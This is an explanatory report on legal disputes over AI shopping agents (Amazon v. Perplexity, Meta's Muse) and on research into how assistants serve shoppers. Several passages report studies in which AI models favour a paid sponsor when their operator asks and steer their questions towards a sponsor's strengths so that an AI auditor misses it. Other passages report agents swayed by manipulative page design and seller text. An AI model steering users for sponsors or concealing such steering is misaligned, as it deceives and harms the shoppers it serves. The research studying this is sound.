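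The judges in that case compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw him out and ban him, even if his friend gave him permission to use the box. On this reasoning, a helper who enters a platform's computers needs the platform's permission as well as the customer's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) observed that no court had applied the rule to AI agents before Judge Chesney did.

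The August panel distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it. In that case, Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's computer. The court assumed that this was access and focused on authorisation. The panel also considered a case about BrandTotal's browser extension, which collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user, and acknowledged that Comet's assistant does more than that. Comet therefore falls between the two cases, and the panel treated the route of the messages as decisive.

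The Supreme Court's ruling in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) helps the shopper more than it helps Perplexity. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, used his valid login to look up a number plate for money. The court held that he had not broken the CFAA, despite his motive, because he was entitled to use the database. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. Amazon's gate is up for the parent when she signs in to her own account, so shopping there with a forbidden tool looks like breaking a rule after being let in, which probably protects her from a hacking claim. But the court expressly left open whether a contract, as well as software, can lower the gate.

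In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the start-up hiQ had copied public LinkedIn profiles, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that copying pages open to everyone was probably not access without authorisation. This would help a program that fetches public prices, but not an agent that signs in to an account. But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement through its copying and its use of fake profiles, and the parties settled on $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Amazon may hope to repeat that result with its amended complaint against Perplexity.

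### Whether the reasoning covers Muse

Meta's Muse instead runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on Meta's cloud and uses a browser there. When the parent asks it for a pushchair, Meta's cloud requests the page from Amazon and signs in with the login she has stored.

| What the court relied on | Comet | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is a tool and not a person | Holds | Holds |
| The shopper sets the task | Holds | Holds |
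| The shopper's own computer contacts the store | Holds | Fails |
| The company's servers do not contact the store | Holds | Probably fails |
| Liability for the company could make its customers accomplices | Holds | Holds |

Much depends on whose computer the virtual machine is. Meta owns the hardware, but it could argue that each user is in effect renting her own computer. Many office workers already use virtual desktops in a cloud company's data centre, and if one of them opens Amazon there, nobody would say that the cloud company has accessed Amazon. So the fact that the browser runs on Meta's hardware doesn't by itself settle who is accessing the store.

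Control alone can't settle the question either, since the court found no access by Perplexity even though Perplexity's servers chose Comet's next steps. With an ordinary cloud desktop, the company owns the machine but the user chooses each click. With Comet, the user owns the machine but Perplexity's model chooses many of the clicks. With Muse, Meta owns the machine and Meta's model chooses the clicks, so neither fact suggests that the access is the user's.

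Courts have disagreed about similar services in copyright law. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, mentions the *Cablevision* case, in which a cable company's customers recorded programmes on machines at its premises. The court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. In 2014, however, the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo, which let each subscriber use a tiny television antenna in its warehouse. Aereo argued that it only supplied equipment that subscribers operated. The Court held that Aereo itself was performing the programmes, partly because its service was so similar to a cable company's. The CFAA is worded differently from copyright law, so neither case settles the question, but *Aereo* shows that a company can't always escape liability by having customers operate its equipment.

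If a court found that Meta does access Amazon, *Power Ventures* would fully apply. Amazon asked Meta to take its store out of Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon then put up a block. Power Ventures lost on similar facts. Meta could still make the lenity argument, and the panel reserved judgment on agents whose makers have different degrees of control. But Amazon would have a much better hacking claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity. So far Amazon has used software to block Muse, and no lawsuit seems to have been reported.

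Under this distinction, two parents could give the same instruction and receive the same pushchair at the same price, yet only one of the agents' makers might have broken the law. WSGR advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and other companies' sites. An agent that runs on the shopper's laptop can avoid those connections, and it also addresses one of Amazon's complaints, since the login can stay on the laptop. But unlike an agent in the cloud, it can't watch for a price drop overnight if the laptop is off.

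### What contract and tort law could still do

The appeals court said it was not establishing a "new legal regime governing agentic AI". In a footnote, it added that Amazon could still regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". Amazon already cites its terms when people send Muse to its store, warning them that continued access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed", Constantin reported.

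Amazon's simplest contract claim would be against its own customers, whom it has little reason to sue. A company that opens its own account could face such a claim itself because it has accepted Amazon's terms, as did whoever opened the accounts behind Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" tool. Contract claims are weaker against crawlers than against agents that sign in. In 2024 a federal judge in California held that Meta's terms did not bar the data company Bright Data from copying public pages while logged out.

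Amazon can sue an agent's maker in tort, which doesn't require a contract between them. One possible claim, according to WSGR, is interference with a contract. Amazon would have to show that the maker knew of its agreement with customers and deliberately caused them to break it, and that Amazon lost something as a result. Amazon can easily prove the maker's knowledge if it has sent a letter demanding that the agent stay away. Loss is harder to prove, because Amazon receives the full price of every pushchair that Comet buys. It would probably have to point to lost advertising, the cost of detecting agents, or returns.

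Another possible claim is trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's movable property, including computers. eBay used it in 2000 against Bidder's Edge, a site that compared auctions and sent eBay's computers up to 100,000 requests a day. The judge ordered Bidder's Edge to stop, partly because other companies might do the same and overload eBay. Three years later, the Supreme Court of California required proof that the interference had harmed the computer system or threatened to. One parent's agent loads about as many pages as she would, so this claim would depend on how many agents visit and how fast they work.

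Trademark law gives platforms a narrower claim. An agent's maker can usually name Amazon to say where the agent can shop, but can't suggest that Amazon approves of it. In-N-Out Burger sued DoorDash in 2015 for using its name and logo while delivering its food without permission. Amazon compares agents to delivery apps, and it could more easily make a similar complaint if shoppers blamed it for an agent's mistakes.

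If an agent bypassed a technical barrier instead of merely ignoring a site's terms, its maker could face a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts tools for bypassing the locks on copyrighted works. Goldman recalls Ticketmaster's 2007 case against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce seats ahead of fans. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories, even though it was the brokers who used the software. That case suggests that Amazon could lose a hacking claim and still stop an agent.

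### The store's door and the shopper's tool

Amazon's position rests on an owner's ordinary right to keep others off its property. It pays for the servers, it has told Perplexity to keep out, and its customers agreed to its rules when they opened accounts. Publishers have a similar interest, and the News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents them, filed a brief supporting Amazon. A newspaper may let a subscriber read behind its paywall but not want her AI company's servers to receive screenshots of every article. The trade group that supported Amazon's rehearing worried more broadly that companies no longer know when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does.

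The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sees the assistant as part of the user's browser. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity. People have always read websites through software the site's owner didn't choose, including ad blockers, password managers and programs that read pages aloud. If an owner's objection could make the software's maker a hacker, browser makers would need every website's approval for each new feature. After the ruling, EFF called the court's reading of the law commonsense.

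The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University raised a different risk, to journalists and researchers who study platforms with automated tools (ACLU, *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). For example, a reporter might investigate whether Amazon shows different pushchair prices to different customers by using software to check from the accounts of several customers who agree to it. Under Judge Chesney's reading, Amazon could make that investigation a possible offence by sending a letter.

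Wu (2026), in a commentary for a Harvard law journal, proposes that courts presume an agent has authorisation when a user directs it. The platform would then have to show why a particular agent should be kept out. A store could presumably do so with evidence that the agent had been draining accounts, but not by complaining that it skips the ads. The proposal would answer the question that the Ninth Circuit avoided, but it would fit poorly with *Power Ventures*, where the users had also given permission.

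Goldman sees no easy answer. If courts enforce a website's rules against any visitor, people will break them by accident, since nobody checks the terms of every site they open. But Amazon's wishes about Perplexity were clear, and he asks why the law shouldn't support them. Part of the difficulty disappears if the remedies differ. Amazon can reasonably close an account or sue for proven losses when a shopper ignores its rules. It is much harder to justify treating the maker of the shopper's browser as a hacker for helping them buy something at full price.

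Neither argument gives the parent a right to have Amazon accept her agent. Some disabled shoppers may have a stronger claim, because US disability law can require businesses to make their websites usable. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit applied that law to Domino's website and app because they connected customers to its physical restaurants. The precedent would therefore help less against a store that sells mostly online. No court seems to have treated a shopping agent as an aid that a store must accept.

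### Whether competition law could open the store

Perplexity won the appeal, but Amazon is still free to block Comet with software. Only a legal duty to deal with outside agents would change that. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity accused Amazon in its appeal brief of trying to stifle competition so that it could promote its own AI tools. Perplexity made the accusation to defeat the injunction, which is much easier than proving a breach of competition law.

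US law leaves even a monopolist largely free to choose its trading partners. The main exception comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about ski resorts in Aspen, Colorado. A company that owned three of Aspen's four mountains stopped offering a joint pass with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell lift tickets to that owner even at the full retail price. The Court upheld a verdict against the company because, by turning away a full-price customer, it appeared to be giving up money to hurt a competitor.

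Amazon's refusal to accept orders from Muse at its own listed prices looks similar, but the Supreme Court said in 2004 that the Aspen case lies at or near the limit of antitrust liability. The Ninth Circuit has since required a plaintiff to show that the monopolist ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, that its only conceivable reason was to sacrifice short-term profit in order to exclude a rival, and that it already sells the same thing to similar customers. Amazon never had an arrangement with Muse that it could end. Amazon and Meta are business partners, as Constantin noted, but their arrangement is for advertising. Since 2023 it has let people buy Amazon goods through ads on Facebook and Instagram.

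Amazon could also defend its refusal as profitable. In the earlier hypothetical, the large platform made more money from the day it refused the assistant, so it gave up no profit. Meta would also have to show that Amazon is a monopolist in a properly defined market, and Walmart's decision to admit Muse would count against that claim.

A judge who ordered a platform to admit outside agents would have to set the terms. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, asks how money will change hands if platforms and agents agree on rules. In 2004 the Supreme Court cited this kind of problem as a reason for courts to avoid forcing companies to deal with each other, since doing so makes judges into price regulators. The Federal Trade Commission's 2023 monopoly case against Amazon, which was due for trial in February 2027, wouldn't solve the problem either, because it is about Amazon's treatment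 of sellers and their prices.

The European Union has gone further in regulating large platforms. Under its Digital Markets Act, the European Commission named Amazon a "gatekeeper" in September 2023 for its marketplace and its advertising business. A gatekeeper must give users, and any company they authorise, free, continuous, real-time access to the data those users generate. A shopper in France could therefore ask Amazon to pass her order history to an outside assistant, which would meet Jassy's objection on that point.

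The right covers data but not buying. Another article of the Act requires gatekeepers to offer fair conditions of access to their app stores, search engines and social networks, but not to their marketplaces. In a 2025 consultation, the EU asked how the Act should deal with AI, which suggests that the Commission doubted whether existing duties were enough.

In the most similar European dispute, Meta is the platform owner, having changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to exclude rival general-purpose assistants. In December 2025 the Commission opened a competition investigation into the change, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend it during the authority's own investigation. Those rivals were already operating on WhatsApp, so they could complain of losing access, whereas Muse never had Amazon's agreement. Still, if regulators establish that WhatsApp must admit competing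 assistants, Meta could make the same argument against Amazon's store in Europe.

Britain's competition authority can impose rules on companies it designates as having "strategic market status". In 2025 it designated Google for search, and Apple and Google for mobile platforms. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 may matter more for shoppers. It lets ministers require businesses in a chosen sector to share a customer's data with companies she has authorised and to let those companies act for her. Ministers have to make regulations for each scheme, so the Act alone doesn't require any shop to admit an agent.

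The model for such schemes is open banking. Under EU rules in force since 2018, which Britain kept when it left the EU, a licensed payment company can start a payment from a customer's bank account with her explicit consent, and the bank can't insist on a contract with that company. The company must identify itself to the bank each time and may not store sensitive payment data. The bank can refuse it only for documented reasons related to fraud or unauthorised access. A similar rule for shopping would give Amazon the identification and login protection it asks for, but Amazon could no longer refuse agents at will. In the United States, the consumer finance regulator finished a narrower rule on sharing customers' financial data in October 2024 and reopened it in 2025.

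## Whose interests an assistant serves, and what that does to prices

If a law made Amazon admit Muse, the parent would still need Muse to choose a good pushchair. A loyal assistant recommends what the shopper would choose if she knew every pushchair she could buy, the full price of each and what she would care about a month later. An assistant that misreads a pushchair's width has made a mistake, but it is disloyal if it reads the width correctly and still suggests the wider model because the maker paid for the placement. The shopper ends up with the same pushchair either way, so she can't tell from one bad purchase whether the assistant was mistaken or disloyal.

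### What pulls an assistant away from the shopper

A store's own assistant leaves out products the store doesn't sell or link to, and the store gains when the assistant favours products with higher margins or paid placement. The assistant could do both while answering every question truthfully.

A general-purpose assistant can look at the whole market, but its owner may earn money from particular shops. Suppose one shop sells the pushchair for $279 and pays the assistant's owner a 4% fee, while another sells it for $269 and pays nothing. Sending the parent to the second shop saves her $10 and costs the owner $11.16 in fees. An assistant with no such fees can still give poor advice if stores block it. ChatGPT can't read Amazon's current prices, so it may miss a better offer there.

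| What distorts the advice | In a store's assistant | In a general-purpose assistant | What the shopper can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing goods | Rivals' products | Stores that block it or supply no data | Nothing, unless the assistant admits the gap |
| Income from the sale | The store's margin or commission | Fees from partner stores | Usually nothing |
| Advertising | Sponsored products | Ads around the answer | A label, if the ad stays separate from the advice |
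| The questions it asks | May favour a sponsor's strengths | May favour a sponsor's strengths | Only the question |

### Ads and their labels

Google put ads into its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025 and in eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). That is about a seven-hundredth of Amazon's advertising revenue in 2025. OpenAI says the ads do not influence what ChatGPT recommends. Amazon runs both the shop and the assistant that advises its shoppers, and it also sells the ad space.

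Labeling an ad works well when the ad is separate from the advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, point out that people can scroll past sponsored search results or install an ad blocker. A chatbot, however, can argue for the sponsor's product in the same voice it uses for everything else. In their two experiments, with 2,012 people, a chatbot that actively promoted randomly chosen e-books got far more people to pick them than ordinary search placement did. The people it persuaded were not significantly more likely to swap their book for $1 afterwards, which could mean that the persuasion did them little harm or that a $1 offer is too crude a test of regret.

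Models will often favour a sponsor if their operator asks. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a mild instruction to favour a sponsor and a choice between two flights, with the sponsored one costing nearly twice as much. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. The test gives no evidence that OpenAI or Google issues such an instruction.

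Shoppers can get fewer sponsored recommendations by asking the assistant for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a request of about thirty tokens (roughly two dozen words) cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table probably works because it puts the two prices side by side, so that the model as well as the shopper has to take both into account.

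But a table can't correct for a slanted question. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) built an example with two pairs of headphones. The first costs $103 and is strong on a feature the assistant never asks about. The second costs $114 and is more comfortable. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Two simulated shoppers both truthfully answer comfort. One of them cares most about the feature the question left out, but the system bases its recommendations only on their answers, so it picks the second pair for both.

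Instructing GPT-6 Sol to steer the question it asked shoppers towards the sponsor's strengths raised the sponsor's share of recommendations from 40% to 70% across 40 test cases. Telling it only that the platform benefits from one product changed no choices. An AI judge checked 20 of the steered conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, so an auditor who checks only whether the advice fits the answers would miss this kind of steering.

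Ads can also hurt people who pay to avoid them. In the model from *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an AI company that adds advertising makes its middle plans worse so that ad-free subscribers are less likely to switch to a cheaper plan, which lets the company charge them more for the same service. Some users of the fully advertised plan gain, while users of the partly advertised and ad-free plans lose. The quality of a shopper's advice may therefore depend on which plan she can afford.

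### What swayed the agents of 2025

An agent with no sponsor can still choose badly if it responds to things on a page that wouldn't matter to the shopper. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* measured this with a simulator called ACES, which pairs an AI agent with a mock online shop. The shop's results page shows eight products in two rows of four. The products come from Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent sees a screenshot of the page and puts one product in the basket, following instructions to choose what would suit a typical person.

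For each category, the researchers created 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products, changing prices, ratings and review counts, and attaching "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or low-stock tags at random. Random assignment let them isolate each tag's effect on the agents' choices. The table shows what happened to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
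|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The models' choices differed in many other ways. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, and the other two chose it about 25% of the time. All three preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand two. Telling them to ignore position made little difference. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash from the preview to the official version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, so a seller could gain or lose customers overnight without changing anything.

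Ads work on agents despite the small penalty for a "Sponsored" tag, because a seller who buys an ad also gets a better place on the page. The researchers fitted a standard choice model, in which each product gets a score and its chance of selection is proportional to e raised to that score. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the second place in the top row adds 1.78 to the score, while a "Sponsored" tag subtracts 0.135. If the eight products are otherwise identical, the move raises the product's share from 4.5% to 27%, and the tag then lowers it to about 24%.

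Sellers could also appeal to the agents directly. When a second AI rewrote one product's description, that product's share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. All of these models date from 2025, so the figures are now mainly useful as a baseline.

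### Tests of 2026 models

A listing's position seems to matter less to newer agents. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that agents look at more listings than people do and are less deterred by a low rank. Position affected the final choice mostly when the models were set to reason briefly. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of hotel recommendations, found that models recommended the fifth hotel in a list only 3.7 percentage points less often than the first. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model, which favored the first hotel by about 26 points.

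*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) found that wording still affects which products AI agents choose, at least among the mostly older models it examined. The researchers added a sentence such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers" to one of two equivalent products, then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The extra price measures what the sentence is worth to the seller. Six of the sentences and framings won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but their worth ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, or about $4 to $60 on a $279 pushchair.

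The hardest test so far is *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), a set of nine imitation marketplaces. It gave agents requests with exactly one best answer and ran each request in two versions of the same marketplace, one neutral and one that used eight common sales techniques. These included sponsored placements, biased ranking, false urgency and fees that appear late in the purchase. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% in the other. The strongest agent, GPT-5.6 Sol on a low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

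In the general-retail marketplace, sponsored placements alone cut that model's success rate from 100% to 63.3%. In another test, the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. Afterward, they bought it in 48 of 60. The more prominent position changed how agents judged a product they had already been viewing in most runs.

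More reasoning helped. On its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 90% of runs in the general-retail marketplace, even with sales techniques present. But when the catalogue grew to 2,112 products on 88 pages, its success rate fell from 90% in the neutral version to zero. All 50 runs stopped at the first page that had an acceptable product. The agents also assumed priorities that shoppers had not stated. If a request mentioned a laptop's weight before its battery life, they tended to treat weight as more important.

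The researchers fixed much of this by having the agent write down what the shopper wanted before it browsed and check its decision before it paid. In the large catalogue, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from zero to 80%. OpenAI has released newer models since, and some of the gap may already have closed. The tests also did not include human shoppers, who probably would not read all 88 pages of pushchairs either. But they do show that an agent's maker can make it harder to steer, so the maker is partly responsible when the agent makes a bad purchase on a slanted page.

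### Harm without an agreement

A platform decides the order in which a shopping agent sees products, and sellers write the descriptions the agent reads. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, examines what happens when the platform and its sellers independently learn what makes an agent buy. "Tacit collusion" normally means that rival firms settle on high prices without discussing them. A platform and its sellers aren't rivals, and in this case they don't have to be aware of each other.

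Affonso's simulated market has one platform, one AI agent and six sellers, whose products range in quality from 0.20 to 0.90. In each round, the platform decides how to weigh sellers' bids against quality in its ranking, which products get a badge, and whether to show a decoy, an inferior option that makes another look good. Each seller decides how much to bid and how aggressively to write its description. The agent chooses on quality and price, but also favours high positions, badges and persuasive wording. The strengths of these biases are based on experiments such as ACES. Over 20,000 rounds, the platform and sellers learn to repeat their more profitable choices. Affonso ran each version 100 times and measured consumer surplus, the quality of the product bought minus its price.

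| Who adapts | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
| Only the platform | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Only the sellers | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Shoppers lose more than twice the 17.4% they would lose if the two effects just added up, because the platform decides which products appear where the agent looks, and the sellers' wording then turns those positions into sales. When only the sellers adapt, shoppers gain, because the best sellers have the highest margins and so can spend the most on their descriptions, and the ranking by quality already puts them at the top.

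The sellers' tactics still helped shoppers when bids had two-thirds of the weight in the ranking. They became very harmful, cutting surplus by 69.2%, only when the platform ranked entirely by bids. Affonso concludes that the platform controls whether sellers' manipulation does damage. This is hard to address under competition law because each firm is only responding to its own sales figures and the firms have made no agreement.

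The size of the harm depends on how much a product's position influences the agent. Affonso assumed that position counts eight to ten times as much as the differences in quality and price, which fits the 2025 models. With an agent that judged only on quality and price, the extra harm from combining the two strategies fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. If agents now use reasoning to discount position, as Wadi and Ma's results suggest, the effect should be much smaller.

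The platform in the simulation also earns money only from bids and never loses a customer. A real store that kept selling bad pushchairs would lose some customers to Walmart. Prices in the simulation are fixed, so shoppers are worse off only because the agent buys them worse products.

### When accurate advice raises prices

Guo and colleagues instead assume that the assistant has no biases and that sellers can change their prices. Three firms each sell one product, for example a premium, a mid-range and a basic pushchair. A platform hosts two of them and takes a fixed share of those sales. The third is sold elsewhere, and shoppers find it only if an AI shows it to them. Shoppers differ in how much they care about quality, measured by θ, which is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A pushchair of quality q is worth θq to a shopper, so she gains θq minus the price if she buys it.

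Shoppers in the model give too much weight to whichever of price and quality differs more, in proportion, between the two products in front of them. In every outcome the paper describes, price differs more, so they count quality at only a fraction δ of its true worth. Under assistance, the AI ranks all three products correctly for each shopper and shows her the best two, and she then chooses between them with the same bias. Under delegation, the AI picks the best product and she only approves it. The firms know all this when they set prices.

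Suppose the three pushchairs are worth $1,000, $600 and $500 to the average shopper, δ is 0.65, and the platform hosts the premium and basic models. Without AI, the paper's formula for the premium price is 2δΘq<sub>A</sub>(q<sub>A</sub> − q<sub>C</sub>) / (4q<sub>A</sub> − q<sub>C</sub>), where Θ is the highest θ and A and C are the premium and basic models. The premium price is therefore 2 × 0.65 × 2 × 1,000 × 500 / 3,500, or $371, and the basic model sells for $93. (Prices look low because the paper sets production costs at zero.) When an assistant brings in the middle model at $33, the premium price falls to $277 and the basic price to $14.

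A parent with θ of 0.9 values the three at $900, $540 and $450. Without AI she buys the premium pushchair and gains $529. With the assistant she sees the premium and middle models, which are her two best options. The premium one would now gain her $623. But she counts quality at only 65% of its value, so she perceives a gain of $308 from the premium model ($585 minus its $277 price) and $318 from the middle one ($351 minus $33). She buys the middle one and gains $507. She is $22 worse off, although the assistant ranked everything correctly and both prices she used to see have fallen. About 4% of shoppers in this example lose in this way, and every other buyer gains.

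An agent that chose for her wouldn't solve the problem. It would give quality full weight, so the premium firm could charge $426, and she would end up with the middle pushchair and a gain of $489.

Assistance can also raise prices, even when it gives shoppers more choice and ranks products accurately. Suppose that the platform hosts the premium and middle models, that the premium, middle and basic models are worth $3,500, $2,000 and $500 to the average shopper, and that δ is 0.5. Without AI, the middle model is the cheaper option and costs $250. Once the assistant shows the basic model to thrifty shoppers, the middle firm could cut its price to keep them, but it charges everyone the same and would earn less on all its other sales. It gives up the thrifty shoppers and charges $286. Facing less price competition, the premium firm raises its price from $875 to $893.

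The table compares these two cases with a third, where delegation benefits both the platform and shoppers as a whole. The changes are relative to the same market without AI and follow from the paper's formulas.

| Worth to the average shopper | Platform hosts | AI's role | Premium price | Other hosted price | Platform's income | Shoppers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000, $600, $500 | Premium, basic | Assistance | $371 to $277 | $93 to $14 | −38% | +14% |
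| $3,500, $2,000, $500 | Premium, middle | Assistance | $875 to $893 | $250 to $286 | +4% | −0.5% |
| $2,500, $1,500, $500 | Premium, basic | Delegation | $1,053 to $1,150 | $105 to $50 | +14% | +7% |

In the last case, the agent counts quality in full, so the premium firm can charge $97 more. The platform earns more from that increase than it loses on the basic model. Many shoppers who used to settle for the basic pushchair now get a middle one for $300, and their gains are large. But the roughly 53% of shoppers who were already buying the premium model each pay the extra $97, so more than half of shoppers are worse off even though the total improves.

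Delegation can help both sides only when the platform hosts the premium and basic models, the quality gap between them is wide, and the middle model is good enough to help shoppers without drawing too many buyers from the premium one.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out blocking, because the AI always sees all three products, and advertising, because the assistant's ranking ignores the platform's income. The platform can choose between assistance and delegation, but it cannot choose a disloyal assistant, which might earn it more. In the model, the AI also knows exactly what each shopper would pay, and the sellers don't. But Alavi and Nozari (2026) argue in *When Agents Shop for You* that sellers can infer a shopper's willingness to pay from how her agent describes her. For example, a seller may quote her a higher price if her agent mentions her new house and her twins.

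Competition between assistants is also missing. It should keep them loyal to shoppers, since a shopper who gets bad advice from one can try another. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, tested something similar with factual questions instead of shopping. Simulated users moved towards whichever AI system had answered them correctly. The most accurate system won 58% of the questions in the second half of a run when it was present from the start, but only 36% when it joined halfway.

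The threat of users leaving should discipline shopping assistants even less. The users in Kim and colleagues' study learned at once whether an answer was right. But a parent whose pushchair works well enough may never find out that the assistant hid a better one that cost $30 less, so she has no reason to switch assistants.

### Whether blocking protects shoppers

Blocking an agent protects shoppers when they would do better shopping for themselves. This is most likely when the agent stores passwords carelessly, buys without approval or stops at the first acceptable product. Customers also benefit when a store turns away agents with a record of wrong orders.

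The risk that agents will be steered into bad choices is a weak justification for blocking them, because the store controls most of the steering. If sponsored places on Amazon's pages mislead Muse, Amazon could give agents a plain list ranked by quality and price. In Affonso's simulation, a platform that did this made the sellers' tactics harmless.

A block could raise or lower prices. Guo and colleagues' results for a given mode and pair of hosted products also hold when another company runs the assistant, so a block that sent every shopper back to the platform's own two products would reverse the changes in the table. Shoppers would lose about 12% of their total gain in the first case and 6% in the third, and would gain 0.5% in the second. A block lowers prices only where the assistant had led a firm to stop competing for thrifty shoppers, or where firms could charge more because an agent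 gave full weight to quality.

When a store blocks an assistant, some shoppers stay with the assistant and buy elsewhere, and they lose whenever the blocked store had the best offer. Suppose Amazon blocks Muse and is cheapest on four purchases in ten, by $15 on average. A parent who lets Muse choose and never checks Amazon would pay an average of $6 more per purchase. If she does check, she loses a few minutes. Shoppers therefore lose more when they delegate more to the assistant. They also lose more when the blocked store is large, because a small shop is less likely to have had the best price.

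Shoppers who do go back have only the store's own assistant and can't compare its results with those of an outside assistant searching the same store. If Muse could search Amazon, a parent could ask both Muse and Alexa for Shopping to find a pushchair, and notice when Alexa for Shopping put a sponsored one first. Blocking outside assistants removes this check in the store where the assistant's owner has the most to gain from steering shoppers.

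The case that a block protects shoppers is therefore weak when the agent identifies itself, keeps passwords safe and asks before it pays. A large store's block on such an agent probably harms shoppers, though the harm is still small because agents place so few orders. The harm also depends on whether the shopper knows about the block. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that consumers could claim an unfair injury under US consumer-protection law when a platform blocks their agents, especially when the block is covert and they can't reasonably avoid the harm. A Muse user at least learns from Amazon's pop-up that she has to look for herself. When ChatGPT can't read Amazon's pages, the parent sees an ordinary list of pushchairs and learns that Amazon is missing only if ChatGPT tells her.
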